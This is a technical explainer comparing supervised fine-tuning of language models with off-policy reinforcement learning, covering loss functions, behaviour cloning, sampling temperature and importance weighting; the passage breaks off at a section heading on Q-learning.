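# Supervised fine-tuning and off-policy reinforcement learning: how they differ and which distribution shifts they share

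## Background: a language model as a policy, and three ways to train it

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. The two main ways to train it further are supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL). SFT raises the probability that the model will produce a given set of example answers. RL has the model write its own answers, scores them, and makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

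The further training is necessary because continuing a document is a different task from answering a question. Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* illustrates the difference with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which had only been pretrained, continued with George W. Bush and then went on to the governor of Florida, executive orders and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through the later stages, gave Bush's name and dates in office, then stopped. SFT usually comes before RL. Tülu 3 was trained with SFT on about a million example answers, then on about a million pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with RL on about 10,000 prompts.

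The example answers in SFT normally come from a human writer or a model other than the one being trained. Many researchers therefore call SFT "off-policy", an RL term for learning from data that a different policy produced, and some call it a form of off-policy RL. If the name is accurate, the known problems of off-policy RL and their remedies should also apply to SFT. Whether they do depends on what the two kinds of training have in common.

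### Tokens, prefixes and answers

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. Given a text, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. A program draws one token from that distribution, appends it, and feeds the longer text back in, until the model produces a special token that marks the end. If $x$ is the prompt and $y=(y_1,\dots,y_T)$ the answer, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

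$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)\cdot \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\cdots \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{T-1}).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, and each factor is the probability of one token given the prompt and the tokens before it. Suppose the prompt asks for 7 times 8, and the model assigns probability 0.8 to "56" as the first token and 0.9 to the end marker after it. The complete response "56" then has probability $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$.

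This loop has the same structure as the problems that RL studies, in which an agent in some state takes an action, arrives in a new state, and acts again. Lambert's simplest example is a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, the action is to switch the heater on or off, and the reward is one point whenever the room is within two degrees of its target. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. For language models, *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats the prefix (the prompt plus everything written so far) as the state, the next token as the action, and the full answer as the trajectory. The model is then literally a policy, because it computes the probability of each next token after each prefix.

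The environment is unusual because the current prefix and the chosen token completely determine the next state, whereas a thermostat's room follows physics that the thermostat does not control. Tool use is an exception, because search results or program output add text to the prefix that the model did not write. Lambert describes the usual case more coarsely, treating the whole answer as one action with no state transitions, because an answer does not determine which prompt comes next. The two descriptions are compatible: the coarser one suits rewards, which usually arrive once per answer, but we need the token-by-token one to ask which prefixes a model has trained on.

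A policy also determines how often each prefix comes up. Nie (2026), in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, writes the distribution of states under a policy $\pi$, for prompts drawn from a distribution $\rho$, roughly as

$$d^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho,\; y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{N_s}{T}\right],$$

where $N_s$ counts the positions in an answer at which the prefix is $s$, and $T$ is the answer's length. The result is the average share of such positions in the answers that $\pi$ writes. If the model in the multiplication example begins with "54" one time in ten, then one rollout in ten passes through a prefix containing that error. Train the model until "54" has a probability of 0.01, and the same prefix turns up once in a hundred. So training changes what the model does after a given prefix, and it also changes which prefixes the model will meet. A careful person's worked answers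 may contain no prefix with "54" in it at all.

A reward is a number that rates an action or a whole answer. The return is the total reward along a trajectory, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. With language models, $\gamma$ is usually 1 and the only reward comes at the end, so the return equals that reward. A rollout is an answer generated by the model being trained. The demonstrator is the person or model whose answers make up a training set. In RL, the behaviour policy is whatever produced the data, and the target policy is the policy being studied or trained. The demonstrator in SFT has the same role as the behaviour policy in RL.

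### Three kinds of training data

SFT starts from a file of prompts with answers. Each record is a pair $(x, y^*)$, such as the multiplication question and "56". *Select and Improve* (2026) gives the standard objective of maximising $\sum \log \pi(y \mid x)$ over all the pairs in the file. The answers may come from human experts or a teacher model, and *TMS* (2026) stresses that their distribution stays fixed throughout training while the model keeps changing. No record contains a score, and nothing in the file indicates that "54" is wrong or how bad a mistake it would be.

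RL on the model's own rollouts needs less in the file and more outside it. One record is a prompt alone. Alongside the file there is a reward function $R(x,y)$ that can score any answer to any of the prompts, in the simplest case with 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. The quantity to maximise is

$$\sum_{x} \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[R(x,y)\right],$$

and the subscript carries the difference from SFT, because the answers $y$ come from the model $\pi$ as it stands at that moment. The model writes several answers to a prompt, the reward function scores them, an update shifts probability towards the better ones, and the updated model writes the next batch. The reward function can be a program that checks a result or runs tests on code. In RL from human feedback it is a reward model, a separate network that has learned to predict which answers people prefer, and the objective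 usually also includes a penalty for moving far from the model that training started with.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines offline RL as learning from a static dataset of transitions $(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}, r_t)$, each made up of a state, the action that some behaviour policy took there, the next state, and the reward. The paper's examples include patients' treatment histories, with physicians' choices as the actions, and records of human staff talking to customers on a shopping site. For a language model, the next state is the prefix with one token added, so when the reward comes at the end, a record reduces to a prompt, an answer and a score, such as (the multiplication question, "54", 0). The aim is a policy that earns as much reward as possible once it is in use, which may require behaviour that does not appear in the dataset. SFT on the same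 dataset would ignore the scores and imitate "54" as well as "56", unless someone had removed the bad answers first.

### Whose data, and whether more will come

*On-policy* and *off-policy* describe which policy produced the data. In the standard textbook definition, an on-policy method evaluates or improves the same policy that generates the data, while an off-policy method evaluates or improves a target policy using data from a different behaviour policy. The name refers to the data being "off" the target policy. On-policy learning is the special case in which the two policies are the same. The behaviour policy need not be an earlier version of the learner, and can be a hand-built controller or a human expert. This gives some support to calling SFT off-policy, although in the textbook setting the expert's data are used to find out how much reward the target policy would earn, or how it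 could earn more.

*Online* and *offline* describe whether new data keep arriving during training. The tutorial by Levine and colleagues compares three arrangements. In the simplest form of online RL, each version of the policy learns from data it has just collected. Classic off-policy RL trains on a replay buffer, which holds experience from all versions of the policy so far. The newest version keeps adding to the buffer during training, so this method is both off-policy and online. Offline RL collects its dataset once, then trains without interacting with the environment again until training is over.

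Strictly speaking, offline training can be on-policy only for the first update. Even if the model generated every answer in the dataset, that update makes it a slightly different policy from the one that generated them. People often use "on-policy" more loosely. Lambert notes that in work on preference tuning, the term has come to include answers from the same version of the model, such as the checkpoint from before preference training began.

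### Where the prefixes come from, and what happens there

Much of the confusion about training methods clears up if we separate where the prefixes come from and what signal is used to update the model at those prefixes. Nie calls these the state source and the signal source, and complains that algorithm names usually conflate the two. Zhao and colleagues make nearly the same division, which they call "trajectory provenance" and "supervision interface".

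Distillation, the training of a student model on guidance from a teacher model, shows why the questions need separate answers. In offline distillation, the teacher writes the answers and the student learns to reproduce them, using either the tokens or the teacher's full next-token probabilities. In on-policy distillation, the student writes and the teacher provides guidance at each prefix the student has reached. The teacher can be the same model in both cases. In DAgger, an older imitation learning algorithm, an expert likewise supplies the right action in states the learner has visited. Nie's table covers five of the methods below, and offline RL follows the definition from Levine and colleagues.

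| Method | Source of the prefixes | Signal at those prefixes | New data during training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Fixed example answers | The next token of the example | No |
| Offline distillation | The teacher's answers | The teacher's next token, or its next-token probabilities | No |
| On-policy distillation | The student's rollouts | The teacher's next-token probabilities, or short continuations by the teacher | Yes |
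| DAgger | The learner's own trajectories | The expert's action | Yes |
| On-policy RL | The current model's rollouts | A reward | Yes |
| Offline RL | Logged answers from a behaviour policy | The logged reward | No |

SFT and offline RL differ only in the training signal. SFT and DAgger both learn from the right action, but differ in whose mistakes can appear in the prefixes. The full title of *TMS* includes the phrase "Reward-Free, On-Policy SFT", which would be a contradiction if SFT were inherently off-policy. The phrase makes sense if we treat the source of the data and the presence of a reward separately.

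Training signals also differ in how much information they give the model. *On-Policy Distillation*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, calls the signal in SFT dense, because every token has a target, and the signal in ordinary RL sparse. A student model that answers an arithmetic problem with 21 and receives a reward of zero learns that 21 is wrong, but not whether it used the wrong order of operations or miscalculated. The post compares RL to playing chess without a coach, where the only feedback is the result of each game, and offline distillation to watching a grandmaster, whose excellent moves occur in positions that a novice will rarely reach. In this analogy, on-policy distillation is like having a coach grade each of the novice's own moves.

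### The dispute over the word "off-policy"

In their April 2026 survey, Zhao and colleagues call learning off-policy when its updates rely mainly on data from outside the current model: demonstrations, preference pairs, verified solutions, a teacher's outputs, or reused old rollouts. They call it on-policy when the updates rely on fresh rollouts from the current policy. SFT is off-policy by this definition "in the most direct sense", and it remains so even when an earlier version of the same model wrote the answers.

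They put provenance above the form of the loss because it determines which prefixes the model trains on, and therefore which of its failures can show up in training. They explicitly separate this from the offline/online distinction in the RL literature, which depends on whether the dataset is fixed. They offer their classifications as tools of analysis rather than permanent labels. Their definition does not depend on whether there is a reward, and their term is off-policy *learning*.

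Thinking Machines Lab also classifies SFT as off-policy training, but defines the term more narrowly, as training in which the student learns to imitate target outputs from an external source. Taken literally, this definition would exclude offline RL, which uses external data but does not have imitation as its goal.

Another usage restricts the term to methods that maximise a reward. Levine and colleagues use "off-policy reinforcement learning" as an umbrella term for RL algorithms that can use data in which some other policy chose the actions. *SRFT* (2025), a training method that combines SFT and RL, follows this usage in practice by treating SFT and off-policy RL as separate parts of the method. It applies SFT to a set of demonstrations to approximate the expert's behaviour. It also applies what it calls off-policy RL to demonstrations, with an importance weight, a ratio of the two policies'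 probabilities that corrects for the data having come from another policy.

*Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes SFT as closest to behaviour cloning, which imitates a demonstrator through supervised learning on recorded states and actions, without explicit rewards. The survey uses "RL" to mean online RL, while acknowledging that the term can also refer to offline RL. But it also reproduces a derivation from *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) that writes the SFT update as a special case of the RL update.

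Other papers draw a stronger conclusion from the similarity between the formulas. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) treats SFT as an off-policy RL algorithm whose advantage, the measure of how much better an action is than the average one, always equals 1. *GFT* (2026) rewrites the same SFT loss as a special case of on-policy RL with a sparse reward. Much of the disagreement over whether to call SFT supervised learning, off-policy RL or on-policy RL depends on whether a reward must be a score assigned to an answer or can be any factor that takes the reward's place in the equation.

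## What supervised fine-tuning does with fixed data

An SFT run raises the probability of the stored answers by repeating one small update many times.

### One update

Suppose the prompt asks for 7 times 8 and the stored answer is "7 times 7 is 49, and 7 more makes 56". The training program joins the prompt and answer and feeds the whole text to the model. At each position, the model uses the text so far to compute probabilities for the next token, and the program looks up the probability of the token that comes next in the stored text.

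If a model gives "47" a probability of 0.6 and "49" a probability of 0.3 after "7 times 7 is", it would usually continue from "47" when writing its own answer. In training, the next prefix contains "49" whatever the model predicts, because the training file contains "49". Researchers call supplying the true prefix at every position teacher forcing. It makes training fast because the program has every prefix in advance, so the model can process all positions in parallel instead of writing one token at a time. But the model never trains on a prefix containing its own "47", though it may well encounter one in use.

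The penalty at each position is the negative logarithm of the stored token's probability, known as the cross-entropy. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.3 costs 1.20, a probability of 0.9 costs 0.11, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.61. The loss for one record adds these up:

$$\ell(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t}),$$

where $y^*_{<t}$ stands for the stored tokens before position $t$. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, this equals $-\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$, so raising the probability of each token after its true prefix is the same as raising the probability of the whole answer.

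The prompt is part of every prefix but adds nothing to the loss. Lambert calls this prompt masking, so the model learns to produce responses rather than to predict what users will ask. In a longer conversation, developers can compute the loss on only the assistant's last reply or on all of its replies. The program then averages the gradient of the loss over a batch of records (256 sequences for the OLMo 2 models, in Lambert's example), moves the weights a small step against that gradient, and repeats this with the next batch.

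### What happens to the answers that nobody wrote

To see what such a step does, consider a prompt with three possible answers, A, B and C, each one token long. The model gives them probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the file contains B. A language model produces a raw score for each token, called a logit, and converts the logits $z$ into probabilities with the softmax function, $\pi(a) = e^{z_a} / \sum_b e^{z_b}$. The loss is therefore

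$$\ell = -\log \pi(B) = -z_B + \log \sum_b e^{z_b},$$

and its derivative with respect to any logit $z_a$ is $\pi(a)$, minus 1 if $a$ is the stored token. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) writes this as the vector of probabilities minus a vector with a 1 at the stored token and 0 everywhere else. Here that gives $(0.7,\ 0.2 - 1,\ 0.1) = (0.7, -0.8, 0.1)$. Training moves against the gradient, so B's logit rises and the other two fall. If we apply a step of size 1 directly to the logits, the result is:

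| Answer | Probability before | Gradient | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.700 | 0.7 | 0.394 |
| B | 0.200 | −0.8 | 0.504 |
| C | 0.100 | 0.1 | 0.102 |

C's logit falls, but its probability rises slightly because A's logit falls much more. Repeated steps on the same record would eventually lower C's probability too. In a real model the logits depend on shared weights, so a step also changes the probabilities after other prefixes.

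A loses almost half its probability whether it is a wrong answer or a paraphrase of B, because the gradient depends only on the model's probabilities and on which token the file contains. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives this as one reason why likelihood is a poor proxy for quality, since it does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice between synonyms.

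Supervised fine-tuning pushes up the logit of each stored token, and the push is larger when the model gave that token a lower probability. A token with probability 0.99 gets a push of 0.01, while a token with probability 0.01 gets a push of 0.99. The larger push may teach the model a fact it lacked or an annotator's typing error.

### The same loss as behaviour cloning

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, give behaviour cloning a precise form for an expert's recorded trajectories $(s_1, a_1), \dots, (s_H, a_H)$. The most basic version looks for the policy that disagrees with the expert's recorded actions as rarely as possible. The version that they analyse replaces the count of disagreements with the logarithmic loss, which amounts to choosing

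$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \log \pi(a^i_h \mid s^i_h)$$

over $n$ recorded trajectories. Put the prefix $(x, y^*_{<t})$ in place of the state and the stored token $y^*_t$ in place of the action, and this is the SFT loss with the sign reversed. Sun (2024), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, makes the same substitution and gets the same result. Some language-model papers simply use the older name. *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) trains a model on an expert model's reasoning, writes down the standard SFT loss, and labels the stage behavioural cloning.

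SFT is behaviour cloning with a particular kind of state and action. Cloning a driver may involve a continuous action such as a steering angle, for which squared error is a natural loss, and the policy cannot compute how the road conditions will change after it acts. With text, the actions are tokens from a finite vocabulary, and the current text and chosen token determine the next state. These differences affect how well the cloned policy performs, but they do not make SFT a different kind of learning.

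Definitions of behaviour cloning differ on how good the demonstrator has to be. Sun assumes that every recorded action is optimal, whereas Foster and colleagues allow the expert to be any policy. The second definition is the safer description of SFT, because the loss doesn't measure whether the stored answers are good.

### Matching the whole mix of demonstrators

The single record with answer B moved probability away from A, but a large dataset may contain other records that move it back. Suppose many people answered the same prompt, and 70% wrote A, 20% wrote B and 10% wrote C. The gradient for a record with A is $(-0.3, 0.2, 0.1)$, for B it is $(0.7, -0.8, 0.1)$, and for C it is $(0.7, 0.2, -0.9)$. Weighted by how often each answer occurs, the three gradients add up to zero because the model's probabilities already match the proportions in the data. On average, training therefore leaves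 those probabilities unchanged.

This holds in general, and the usual way to show it is with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Write $p(y \mid x)$ for the share of demonstrators who answer prompt $x$ with $y$. The forward KL divergence puts the data's distribution first:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \sum_y p(y \mid x) \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)} = -H(p) - \sum_y p(y \mid x) \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

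The last term, with its minus sign, is the average SFT loss. $H(p)$, the entropy of the data, measures how varied the answers are, and training cannot change it. Minimising the SFT loss therefore minimises the forward KL divergence. Lambert derives the same result in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal. In the example, the loss is then at its minimum of about 0.80, because no model can predict which of the three answers the next record will contain.

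With enough data and a sufficiently flexible model, SFT therefore reproduces the whole mix of demonstrators. If a tenth of them make a certain mistake, the model makes it a tenth of the time. Omitting an answer that demonstrators give raises the loss sharply. Suppose half the demonstrators write A and half write B. A model that gives A a probability of 0.999 and B 0.001 has an average loss of about 3.45, against 0.69 for a model that splits its probability evenly. This property is called mass-covering, and it applies to bad answers as much as to good ones. Reversing the two distributions in the divergence gives a different objective, which penalizes omissions much less.

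Sun notes that minimising the forward KL between distributions of complete answers gives the ordinary SFT loss. If the distributions are instead over prefixes paired with their next tokens, the loss is nearly the same but gives early tokens in an answer more weight than late ones. Sun interprets the extra weight as a way to limit errors that begin early and spread.

Most prompts in an SFT dataset come with only one answer, so a model can learn the mix of possible answers only by generalising across similar prompts. Long training on a small dataset pushes it towards repeating the stored answers instead. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) found that standard SFT makes a model's outputs less varied in meaning than those of the pretrained model, and that this loss gets worse with scale. Because the comparison was with the pretrained model rather than the people who wrote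 the SFT data, some of the loss may reflect a narrower dataset that the model copied accurately. Still, learning the task does not seem to require losing this much variety. On story writing, the paper's modified training method closed about 85% of the gap in variety for a model with 2.5 billion parameters, which also scored slightly higher on school mathematics than the one trained with standard SFT.

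### How good a clone can be

If a model reproduces the mix, its quality follows directly. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, consider $k$ experts who are equally likely to answer any given prompt, with unlimited data and a model that can fit any distribution. The model that minimises the cross-entropy is the average of the experts, $\bar{f} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i f_i$. Expected reward is linear in the probabilities, so

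$$R(\bar{f}) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i).$$

A clone trained to imitate three demonstrators who are right 90%, 60% and 30% of the time is right 60% of the time, which matches their average but is well below the best demonstrator.

The result applies when the program samples tokens from the model's unmodified probabilities. Most systems can also sample at a lower temperature. The program divides the logits by a number $\tau$ below 1 before the softmax, which raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose each of many demonstrators answers "56" 40% of the time and otherwise picks one of six wrong numbers, each with a 10% chance. An exact clone is right 40% of the time. At $\tau = 0.5$ it is right 73% of the time, and as $\tau$ approaches 0 it always answers "56". Sampling at low temperature works like a majority vote among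 the demonstrators, in which the correct answer wins because their independent mistakes are spread across several wrong answers.

Lowering the sampling temperature can amplify mistakes that many demonstrators share. If 45% of demonstrators write the wrong answer "54" and 40% write the correct answer "56", a model that reproduces these frequencies is right 40% of the time. At a temperature near zero, it is almost always wrong.

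Zhang and colleagues tested the prediction with chess. They trained small transformers to predict the next character in records of human Lichess games, leaving out all players above a certain rating. The models received no ratings. At a temperature close to zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not play better than the players it learned from. This is probably because stronger players choose more similar moves, so a vote has fewer scattered errors to remove. The researchers did measure less variety in the 1500 dataset. For the 1000 model, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, with much larger gains in a few positions where a blunder would have greatly reduced that chance.

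In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found the same effect in a fine-tuned language model. They invented a world of fictional people and places, created 100 simulated experts who each had only 20% of the facts right, and fine-tuned GPT-2 on paragraphs the experts wrote. At the lowest temperature, the model got more than 80% of the facts right. At temperature 1, it stayed close to 20%, as expected from the averaging argument.

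Their other experiments relax the assumptions behind the ceiling. In practice, a lawyer answers more legal questions than a cryptographer does. When simulated experts likewise wrote mainly about what they knew, a model trained on enough of them approached perfect accuracy, although each expert knew at most 10% of the facts. The model beat every individual expert while only matching its data, because most of the stored answers to any question came from experts who knew the subject. More precisely, then, the ceiling is that an exact clone, sampled at temperature 1 on prompts that the data cover, scores as well as the average stored answer to the same prompt.

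This limit doesn't apply to prompts outside the data, because they have no stored answers to average. Abreu and colleagues asked their model questions that neither of two experts could have answered alone, because the answers required combining facts from both. The model got 34% right, compared with 20% for a simple guessing strategy. When it wrote out the intermediate step, it got more than 60% right.

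How much this matters outside controlled experiments depends on the demonstrators. Stiennon and colleagues fine-tuned models on summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts, then sampled at temperature 0. Human judges preferred the summaries from a supervised model with about 13 billion parameters over the users' own only 43% of the time. On news articles, a supervised model sampled at low temperature surpassed its reference summaries, largely by copying from the article. But those references were weak, since the judges also preferred the article's first three sentences to them. Sampling at low temperature can remove scattered errors in the demonstrations, but it gives the model no information about which common habits are bad.

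### What the procedure leaves out

SFT uses no reward, so nothing in training indicates whether an answer in the data is correct. Foster and colleagues measure a model's success by whether it earns nearly as much reward as the expert it imitates, but the model never receives that reward during training. The loss can fall just as smoothly on a file of wrong answers as on a file of correct ones.

SFT also doesn't compare answers. Like *Distill Where You Fail*, *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) sets SFT's advantage to 1 for every stored token, so an excellent answer and a mediocre one get the same weight. Alternatives to the stored answers lose probability only because probabilities must add up to 1, whereas in RL an answer can lose probability because it scored badly.

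SFT also has no value estimate. Its loss has no term for predicting how well an answer will turn out from a given prefix. Nor does SFT perform credit assignment over time, which means working out which earlier actions led to a later success or failure. If a stored answer reads "54, no, 56", SFT raises the probability of "54" after the prompt and the probability of the correction after "54". The loss at the first token does not depend on what that token leads to, because the stored answer already fixes what comes next.

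Finally, SFT by choice does not use the model's own behaviour to produce new training data. As Sun points out, the environment's workings are fully known, so the model could write its own answers at any time during training, even when no human is available to judge them. Behaviour cloning on recordings of a real helicopter would need a simulator or more flying to produce new data.

### Pretraining has the same loss

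Pretraining uses the same update described above. The model receives the true prefix at every position, the loss is the cross-entropy of the next token, and the gradient is the vector of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted at the entry for the token in the file. Lambert states that SFT uses the same loss function as pretraining. The practical differences he lists are different data, a mask over the prompt, and smaller batches. For example, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model used batches of 1,024 sequences in pretraining and 256 in SFT. If a web page contains the multiplication question followed by "56", the gradient at "56" is the same as for an SFT record with an identical prefix.

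Anyone who argues that SFT is a form of RL also has to explain whether pretraining is one. The form of the loss alone can't distinguish the two, because the same algebra works for any text. The text is also off-policy in both cases, because the model being trained did not write it.

In *Diversity or Precision?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) treat each next-token prediction in pretraining as a complete one-step RL problem, in which the token in the text earns a reward and every other token earns zero. They then varied those rewards while pretraining models of up to 20 billion parameters, to see which settings gave later RL a better starting point. This view is consistent and evidently useful for designing losses, but it stretches the term "reinforcement learning" to cover ordinary next-token prediction on fixed text.

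One could also argue that SFT data are special because someone chose them for their quality, so the choice itself acts as a reward. This argument depends on how people assembled the dataset, not on the loss. It applies better to carefully vetted demonstrations than to a collection of whatever answers were available, and it also applies to a pretraining corpus from which developers have filtered out the worst pages.

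## What off-policy reinforcement learning adds: rewards, importance weights and value estimates

Off-policy RL can learn from the same stored answers as SFT, but it needs a reward for each answer and a way to account for a different policy having written them. Policy-gradient methods change how much each answer counts in training. Q-learning predicts how much reward will follow each action and uses those predictions to choose actions.

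### Rewards and importance weights

A policy-gradient method moves the model's parameters in the direction that raises expected reward fastest. When the model writes the answers itself, that direction is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

The last factor is the step that SFT would take on the answer $y$. RL multiplies that step by the reward, so an answer with reward 1 gets the full step and an answer with reward 0 gets none.

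If a behaviour policy $\mu$ wrote the answers, a plain average over them gives the wrong direction, because the log contains each answer as often as $\mu$ wrote it. Importance sampling corrects this by multiplying each record by the ratio of the two policies' probabilities:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\, R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

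Suppose an old model answered the multiplication question with "56" half the time and "54" half the time, while the current model would write them 80% and 20% of the time. Each logged "56" gets a weight of $0.8/0.5 = 1.6$, and each "54" gets $0.2/0.5 = 0.4$. The average reward in the log is 0.5. The weighted average is $0.5 \times 1.6 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0 = 0.8$, which is the average reward the current model would earn, computed without sampling answers from it. This works only for answers that the old model had some chance of writing, because reweighting cannot add answers that are missing from the log.

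### Why long answers make the weights unusable

The importance weight for a whole answer is a product with one factor per token. If each factor is equally likely to be 1.1 or 0.9, the average weight is exactly 1 at any length, but an answer of 1,000 tokens with 500 factors of each kind has a weight of $(1.1 \times 0.9)^{500}$, or about 0.007. The average stays at 1 because a few answers with unusually many factors of 1.1 have enormous weights.

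*Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) shows that the variance of the weight for an answer of $H$ tokens is $(1+\delta)^H - 1$, if the factors are independent and each has variance $\delta$. In the example $\delta$ is 0.01, so the variance is 1.7 at 100 tokens and about 21,000 at 1,000 tokens. With any practical batch size, an update from 1,000-token answers would depend mostly on whether the batch included a heavily weighted one.

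Researchers therefore use weights that vary less, though this usually adds some bias. For an answer with four tokens whose ratios are 1.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 0.5, the table gives the weight that each of four methods would put on the step for the third token.

| Ratio used | Weight on the third token | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Product over the whole answer | 0.72 | Exact, with very high variance |
| Product up to this token | 1.44 | Exact if the advantage depends only on the text so far; lower variance |
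| This token alone | 1.2 | Low variance, but ignores how the model reached this prefix |
| Geometric mean over the answer | 0.92 | Stays in a moderate range, but is no longer an exact correction |

The third row is the usual choice. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) uses it, and Lambert, in *Lecture 3*, calls GRPO the go-to algorithm for RL on language models. A token ratio does not correct how often each prefix appears in the log. In the earlier example, training made answers that begin with "54" ten times rarer, so a log from before that training contains the prefix ten times as often as the current model would produce it. A token ratio can correct the probability of writing "no" after "54", but not how often "54" appears.

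Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *FlashREINFORCE* that this error, the gap between the token-weighted objective and the true expected reward, is at most $2A_{\max}\left(\sum_t \varepsilon_t\right)^2$. Here $\varepsilon_t$ is the largest total variation distance between the two policies at position $t$, and $A_{\max}$ is the largest possible advantage. Small differences at many positions can therefore matter as much as one large difference. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) adds that an update can improve the token-weighted objective while lowering the reward the model actually earns.

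Even token ratios can take extreme values. According to *Beyond Precision* (2026), unmodified importance sampling is infeasible for long responses at both the token and sequence levels, so practitioners truncate the weights at a maximum or drop records with extreme weights.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm from which GRPO descends, clips the objective instead. As Lambert's lecture explains, with a clipping range of 0.2, a token in a better-than-average answer gets no further push upward once its probability exceeds 1.2 times its old value. A token in a worse-than-average answer gets no further push downward once its probability falls below 0.8 times its old value. Clipping does not block updates that reverse a change in the wrong direction. If the probability of a token in a better-than-average answer has fallen to 0.7 times its old value, the update still pushes it upward.

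### Slightly stale rollouts

The most common off-policy data in current language-model RL are rollouts from a slightly older version of the same model. They arise because generating answers is slow. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which generation took from 70% to more than 90% of each training step when the trainer waited for every answer to finish. During that wait, a few very long answers can leave most of the hardware idle.

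Asynchronous training avoids the wait by updating the model while other machines are still generating answers. According to *PEARL* (2026), industrial developers are increasingly adopting this approach. Its drawback is policy lag, the number of updates between the version that wrote an answer and the version trained on it. In the run that *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes, tokens came from a model that was five versions old on average.

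Rollouts can also be off-policy without asynchronous training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives two causes. Developers generate a large batch of rollouts and split it into smaller batches, so the model has already changed by the time it trains on the second of these. Developers also use different software for generating text and for training the model, and the two programs can compute slightly different probabilities from identical weights.

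These data are still very close to on-policy. In the Beam run, the log-probabilities of a token under the sampling and training policies differed by 0.0085 on average, which corresponds to a ratio within about 1% of 1. The sampling program can also record each token's probability as the model writes it, so the denominator of the ratio is known. Human writers, however, may differ greatly from the model, and nobody knows how likely they were to write each token.

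Several developers correct for staleness one token at a time. *GLM-5* (2026) describes training for coding and search agents, which are models that use tools over many turns. It divides each token's current probability by its recorded probability and restricts the ratio to a range around 1. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that using the recorded probabilities avoids the extra computation with a separate old policy that an earlier design required, but introduces a controlled amount of bias. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) uses the same correction and excludes any token whose ratio falls outside the range.

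Excluding a token does not correct the stale prefixes of the tokens after it. Hu and colleagues therefore accept or reject whole trajectories. They measure how much the model's probability for each sampled token has changed since generation, average this over the trajectory, and discard the trajectory if the average exceeds a threshold. With a lag of about four updates, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained stably for 6,000 updates, and its accuracy on problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 21.7% to 33.7%. Without the threshold, accuracy levelled off after about 4,000 updates, and a variant that masked single tokens collapsed near update 1,200, so neither failure would have appeared in an experiment of a few hundred updates.

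Some methods omit importance weights. *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses a procedure that samples answers, takes $S$ steps on them weighted only by reward, and then samples again. When $S$ is above 1, the later steps no longer follow the policy gradient. They move the model towards a fixed target, which is the old model's distribution with each answer's probability multiplied by its reward. For a simple problem with one action per answer and positive average rewards, the paper proves that the procedure still converges to the best action for any fixed $S$.

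Staleness can help in this setting. If there are $K$ actions and the best one starts with a small probability $x$, the on-policy version can stay near worse actions for on the order of $x^{-(K-1)}$ steps. A suitable $S$ reduces this to order $x^{-1}\log(1/x)$. With four actions and $x = 0.01$, ignoring constant factors, the number of steps falls from a million to about 460. The proof does not cover long answers, but it shows that uncorrected off-policy data are not always harmful when the model keeps supplying new samples.

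### Q-learning passes value backwards

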